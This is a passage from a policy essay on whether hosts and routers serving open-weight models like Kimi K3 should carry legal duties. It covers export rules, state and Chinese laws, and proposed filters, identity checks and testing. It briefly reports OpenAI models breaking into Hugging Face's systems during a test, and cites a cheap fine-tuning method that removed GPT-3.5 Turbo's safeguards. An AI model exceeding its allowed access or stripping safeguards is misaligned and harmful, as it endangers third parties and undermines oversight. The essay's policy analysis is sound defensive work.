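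It is also unclear how to count the TPP. Suppose 64 customers share a server with eight B300s, and one of them is Chinese. If BIS counts the whole server, the host reaches the limit with 28 such servers. If it counts only the Chinese customer's share of the work, the host could have 1,777 of them. Under the first method, a single Chinese customer could trigger the rule for a service that gives every customer access to the same large group of servers, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

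So ordinary sales by the token probably don't need a licence. But a host outside the United States that sells billions of tokens a day to one Chinese company has a real risk of breaking the rule, and should ask BIS before February. Hosts can use the comment period to ask for a clear definition.

The rule could affect routers even though they don't own accelerators. A data centre may ask a host who its customers are, but a host that gets most of its requests through OpenRouter knows only that OpenRouter sent them. To keep its supply of chips, the host may ask for checks on who owns OpenRouter's larger customers. OpenRouter currently asks most of them for little more than contact and payment details.

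The rule affects some Chinese developers more directly. If Moonshot rents accelerators in Southeast Asia to run its own API, the data centre needs a licence once Moonshot and other covered companies have access to more than 12 million TPP there. American hosts could gain customers because they can run K3 in the United States without this limit. BIS also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

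### State laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open-weight models.

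Few open-weight models are likely to reach this threshold, because a mixture-of-experts model needs relatively little computation for each token. To reach it, K3 would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens, and Amazon's Ergo, which has 55 billion active weights, on about 300 trillion. Both amounts are implausible for now. The most capable open-weight models can therefore be subject to the EU's strictest rules but exempt from California's.

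New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law puts duties on a company that merely runs someone else's model.

Another California law does apply to companies that distribute models. From 2027, websites that offer weights for download, such as Hugging Face, may not knowingly supply generative AI systems that fail to put hidden labels in the content they create. The labels are for images, video and audio, so the law matters mainly for image generators and hardly at all for text models such as K3.

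The same law requires large developers of image, video and audio generators to end a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the labelling function. A developer can do this with a business customer that uses its API. If the developer has published the weights, it can still end the licence, but the customer keeps a working copy of the model.

The federal government may challenge some of these laws. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to set up a group to fight state AI laws in court. The order doesn't repeal any state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

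### China

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers it as a service to the public in mainland China. They explicitly cover services offered through an API, so a host has duties even if it didn't train the model. The same host would have no duties under the EU's rules for models.

In China, the company that offers the service is responsible for what the model produces. If the model generates illegal content, which includes many kinds of political speech, the company has to stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and has to register with the regulator before it opens. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

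Chinese rules also require many of these services to verify users' identities, typically through a mobile phone number. A Chinese host can therefore often identify the person behind a request, which an American host usually can't when the request comes through a router and an app.

The 2023 rules don't cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A factory in Shenzhen can run K3 for its own engineers without registering it. The rules also let the authorities block foreign services that don't comply. OpenRouter could therefore lose Chinese users because the Chinese authorities block it, as well as because American developers restrict which countries can use their models.

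None of these rules, as adopted, requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. But developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek also run public services in China, so they have to train their models to satisfy the regulator. A host in California may therefore serve a model that avoids questions about Chinese politics, even if the host adds no filters itself.

The Chinese government could restrict the publication of weights through its export controls, which already cover some AI technologies. It used these controls in 2020 to gain a say in the sale of TikTok's recommendation system. A similar restriction on weights could keep the next Kimi model from foreign hosts, but it would not affect the copies of K3 and K3.1 Pro they already have.

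## Should hosts and routers carry more duties?

Outside China, a host that serves an open-weight model unchanged has hardly any duties under AI law. When American companies argued in public about open-weight models in the summer of 2026, they argued mainly about whether the government should restrict the models themselves. The question of whether hosts should have more duties got little attention.

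### The July letter

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, US officials considered limits on Chinese models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir released their own letter, Fortune (2026) reported. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and published it as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

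The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own, make suppliers compete, and give customers control over their data. They admit that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, because those defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They also consider it risky to rely on a few closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

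They ask the government to help start-ups get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They propose no duties for hosts. Many of them, including Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Amazon, are hosts that earn money by running models other companies paid to train. OpenRouter and its owner Stripe are not on the list, but their absence doesn't show that they disagree.

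Hugging Face also signed, and had a recent reason to value open weights. In July, OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test that went wrong. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the company first tried analysing the attack with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the model's safeguards didn't identify the company as the victim. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and contained the attack quickly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a reprint of a CNBC report.

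OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI didn't sign the letter at first but backed it within two days, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) noted that this left Anthropic as the best-known company that had refused.

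### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answered on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would do nothing about cyber or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

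He prefers narrower measures. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. The signatories' main example is software, where a defender can often fix a flaw soon after finding it. Both examples are plausible, but we can't infer much about one field from the other.

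Critics suspected Anthropic of a commercial motive. According to The Next Web, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that it was more interesting who hadn't signed than who had. Anthropic does gain if customers distrust open-weight models, but Lee and most of the signatories have the opposite commercial interest.

Amodei also writes that it is very difficult to apply safeguards to open-weight models or monitor their use. That is true of a copy on someone's own server, but a host can do both for the models it runs. Neither Amodei nor the signatories discuss whether hosts should be required to do so.

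### The case for rules on hosts

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early proposal for regulating AI through intermediary companies. It proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power have duties like those of banks, which check customers and keep records to prevent money laundering. These "compute providers" would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what their largest customers are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules.

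The proposal targets only customers that train or run frontier AI on a large scale. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Few customers could arrange a run that size, and it would be hard to hide. Billing records and measurements of chip use would usually show whether a customer was training a model or running one, so the provider wouldn't have to read the customer's data.

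Their definition of a compute provider excludes hosts that sell answers by the token, though they add that the same roles could work for such hosts. The scale is very different, since running Kimi K3 takes eight B300s, an ordinary order for a company that rents out GPUs.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the approach to inference. Ansari rates 20 possible controls and finds that large commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. The ratings are one person's judgement, and a second person checked seven of them. Ansari also assumes that the host cooperates and that the user has low or medium skill, and considers none of the controls adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

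For open-weight models, the argument goes like this:

1. Few people can run the largest models themselves.
2. Most use of these models therefore passes through hosts that a government can identify.
3. Hosts can see what customers ask for and can refuse.
4. Rules on hosts can therefore reduce misuse without a ban on publishing weights.

### Cheaper hardware and better small models

Rules on hosts would completely miss a criminal group that rents a server and runs K3 itself.

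More people will be able to do the same as prices fall. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an estimate that AI hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, a day's rent for such a server would fall from about $1,300 to $450 in three years. Improvements in the models lower prices even more. Gomes also cites a finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

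Supporters of rules on hosts can reply that developers keep making larger models, so the strongest abilities will still need a data centre. That will probably be true for some years, but today's abilities will be just as dangerous when they fit on a desktop computer. The rules would therefore delay wide, unsupervised access to each new level of ability, and the delay is useful only if people fix vulnerable systems in the meantime.

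### Hosts abroad

A government can easily find the hosts in its own country, since they have offices, bank accounts and advertised prices, but their customers can easily switch to a host in another country.

A host's customers could leave in an afternoon. National Law Review describes a similar move by Chinese companies, which began renting chips in neighbouring countries, but that move required new data centres.

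Heim and colleagues warn that rules in one country would push malicious users and risky projects to places with less scrutiny. As one remedy, they suggest that the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries with similar rules, much as access to the American banking system depends on following international standards against money laundering. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

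Control over the supply of chips could plausibly be used to impose duties on hosts in Malaysia or Brazil, and under the November rule on remote access, foreign data centres are already expected to identify some of their customers. It would give much less leverage over hosts in China. DeepSeek and Moonshot could go on serving foreign customers from Chinese data centres whatever American hosts had to do.

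### What a host would notice

A host can read an ordinary prompt, but it may not recognise a harmful one. Suppose a host gets 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are part of a crime. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which is the upper limit Anthropic gives for its distillation classifier. The filter would flag about 10,090 requests a day, including 90 that were part of a crime. If the host blocked them all, more than 99% of the blocked requests would be innocent. Reviewing them by hand would require a large staff.

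Reviewing an account's requests over time works better than judging each one alone, because 50 related requests are stronger evidence than one odd request. But it takes longer. According to The Next Web (2026), Amodei has acknowledged that a developer can often identify distillers only after they have collected a great deal. The host also has to keep records, which creates the privacy risks described earlier. A customer who uses confidential computing or spreads requests over several hosts would still escape most of this monitoring.

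### Where the users would go

Gomes argues that restrictions can reduce what authorities see more than they reduce risk, because people move to foreign services, local models or tools their employer has forbidden. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people get around bans, but it is weak evidence of how many would leave a host that asked for identification.

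Whether the rules do any good depends on the size of this effect. Suppose 100 people misuse models through American hosts, and new rules drive 60 of them away. If 45 of the 60 switch to services that keep no records or won't share them, the rules prevent 15 cases of misuse, but the police may find it harder to catch the 45 who switched.

Gomes expects fewer people to leave if they have a supervised alternative that is affordable and easy to use. Hosted open-weight models are already such an alternative to running the weights privately. This is a good reason to keep any duties light, since a host that is unpleasant to use will lose honest customers and will no longer be able to notice dishonest ones.

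The argument therefore applies best to opportunistic people with little skill, who would give up if the first two hosts refused them. It applies little to organised groups and not at all to states. Six proposals try to use this limited advantage, and some are more sensible than others.

### Identity checks above a usage threshold

The company that holds the customer's account would have to verify the customer's identity once spending passed some limit. OpenRouter would do this for requests sent through it, because the host doesn't know who the customer is. Checking a passport costs a few dollars at most, and Stripe already sells such checks. Finding out who really owns a foreign company takes far more work.

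A spending limit is a poor way to catch misuse, because misuse costs little. If customers had to identify themselves only after spending $1,000 in a month, a hacker could first make about 840 attempts at AISI's simulated company network with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Distillers could also stay below the limit. At the answer length and price assumed earlier, the average account in Anthropic's February accusation would have spent only about $21.

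Banks have the same problem with customers who split large sums. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. But banks identify every customer who opens an account, so they can add up that customer's deposits. A host that identifies only its large customers can't tell that 50 small accounts belong to one person.

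Identifying everyone would fix this, but it would greatly reduce privacy and shut out people without accepted documents. A 2024 US proposal would have made American cloud companies verify all their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues report criticism that it would do little against cyber threats, harm privacy and make American companies less competitive. They preferred to check only customers using enough computing power for frontier AI. Ansari points out that such checks are harder for inference, where hosts get huge numbers of small, automated requests.

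It would be better to base duties on what the customer wants to do. Hosts could be required to verify people who ask for a model without filters and companies that resell access, and to act on obvious signs, such as hundreds of accounts that share a payment card. The chip rule's standard for knowledge would be useful here. According to Jones Day, a supplier "knows" something under that rule if it is aware of a high probability of it, so a host under the same standard couldn't protect itself by ignoring such signs.

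### Shared abuse reports

A person banned by one host can open an account with another the same day. Hosts, routers and developers could tell each other about banned accounts, directly or through a central body such as NCMEC, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material. A coded form of the payment details, the category of abuse and the date would often be enough, without sharing any prompts.

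A shared list would mainly harm people whom a host bans by mistake. They now lose one account, but with a shared list they could lose access to every host that takes part, so the system would need a quick appeal and an expiry date for each entry. The list would also miss first offenders, people who use a new card and users of hosts that don't take part. It would not have included the person in the earlier example who split a plan into four harmless questions.

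Under set conditions, American law protects banks from lawsuits for sharing suspicions of money laundering with each other. Hosts would probably want similar protection before they agreed to share information. Punishing companies for every missed case is risky, because banks respond to such penalties by reporting weak suspicions to protect themselves. NCMEC already has trouble interpreting the AI-related reports it gets. A voluntary system limited to serious, confirmed cases would be cheaper and probably more useful.

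### Safeguards required of hosts

A law could require hosts of the most capable models to run a filter for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A filter with 1 billion weights that reads every token would add about 1% to the computation needed to run K3, which uses 104 billion weights per token. Staff, appeals and lost customers would cost hosts more than the extra computation.

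This proposal has a clear advantage over safeguards inside the weights because, as Ansari points out, controls around a model can stay in place after fine-tuning removes those inside it. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, broke down the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Hosts that sell fine-tuning offer the same opportunity with open-weight models. A required filter would also cover uncensored versions of K3.

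The filter would miss anyone who runs the weights themselves, and it would sometimes block legitimate users. Hugging Face's experience in July shows how harmful that can be in an emergency. Hosts should be able to switch off the hacking part of the filter for security teams they have verified in advance. It would be better to start with the biological part, because fewer people have a legitimate need for what it blocks and the consequences of misuse are more serious.

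Cloud companies already scan for known images of child abuse, but this is a weak precedent for screening requests to a model. A computer can match a known image almost exactly, whereas a request to explain a piece of malware looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or the victim's IT department.

### Checks that the host serves the named model

A regulator, a router or an independent laboratory could buy answers from hosts without announcing it and compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Inspectors test petrol pumps and shop scales in much the same way. Checking 20 hosts of K3 every week, with a B300 server rented for an hour per check, would cost about $56,000 a year for the server and several times that for staff.

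Such checks need no customer data, and they would give buyers and safety researchers a better idea of what they are using. They would miss a host that recognises the tester's account and gives it better service than other customers get, and they would also face the difficulties with partial replacement and closed models described earlier.

The checks would do little to prevent misuse directly, but they would support other rules, because a safety test of K3 doesn't apply to a host that runs something else under that name. Similarly, Heim and colleagues want spot checks on compute providers because companies that enforce rules on others need some supervision themselves. OpenRouter could start testing its hosts and publishing the results without a law requiring it.

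### Testing before publication

Amodei would require developers to test capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The July signatories also support rigorous testing and want protections to address demonstrated harms. The two sides are therefore closer on this issue than the public argument suggested, though they disagree about whether the tests should be compulsory.

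Some testing is possible without much delay, since the British and American institutes had cyber results for K3 before its weights were public. Most of the expense of such tests is experts' time, because running the model costs little. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss would take longer and cost more, but would be the most useful.

It is harder to decide what should happen after a bad result. An American agency can't stop a company in Beijing from uploading a file, and Amodei himself says that testing would have to be global to be effective. But if American hosts were allowed to serve only models that had been tested, Moonshot would have a good reason to take part, because it wants a share of those hosts' revenue. Heim and colleagues suggested that compute providers might refuse to run unlicensed models, though unlike a host, which always knows which model it sells, a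 company that only rents out hardware often can't see which model its customer is running.

If a developer refused, ordinary customers would have to wait or use a foreign host. The rule would also let the government keep out foreign competitors in the name of safety. To limit that risk, the government could set a deadline for the testers and approve the model if they missed it.

### Disclosure of a model's origin

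Rules could require developers and app makers to state which earlier models a model comes from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" for each published model, listing the model's ancestry, the origin of its safety training and its safety test results. This approach would be broader and more informative than the plan to make American companies name the Chinese models they use, because it would apply to models from every country and record later changes to them.

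Writing the card takes little work if each developer in the chain has kept records. Hugging Face could require a card with every upload. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes the site as close to an "obligatory passage point" for people who run models on their own machines, so the requirement would reach some users whom no rule on hosts can reach, though they could still get files elsewhere.

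A card can also be false. For years, Britain's company register published the owners' names it received from companies without verifying them. Outsiders sometimes discover that a model was built on another that its developer didn't disclose, as they did with Cursor's Composer 2, but nobody can rely on that. Knowing a model's origin would help a hospital choose one, but it wouldn't stop anybody from misusing the model.

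### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Effect on a novice using a host | Effect on a group running its own copy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks above a threshold | Small, because misuse is cheap | None | Privacy, exclusion of people without documents |
| Shared abuse reports | Moderate after a first ban | None | Mistaken bans that spread |
| Required filters | Probably the largest | None | Blocked security work and research |
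| Checks on the served model | Almost none | None | Testers and servers |
| Testing before publication | Large only if a bad result has consequences | Possible, if the developer fixes or withholds the model | Delay |
| Disclosure of origin | None | None | Record keeping |

Of the six measures, only testing before publication could affect people who run their own copies, because it happens before the weights are public. Filters are the most direct measure against novices. Checks on the served model are worth having even if they prevent no crime, because customers should get what they pay for. Identity checks based on spending alone are the weakest measure, although they most resemble the checks banks are known for.

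The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that limits on access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors. Duties on hosts could likewise favour large hosts. If the duties cost each host $500,000 a year, they would take 2.5% of revenue from a host that earns $20 million and 0.05% from one that earns $1 billion. A government could exempt small hosts, as Moonshot's licence does, but then people who wanted to avoid the rules would use those hosts. It would be better to apply a few cheap duties to every host of the most capable models, and to have a public body supply the filter and run the tests.
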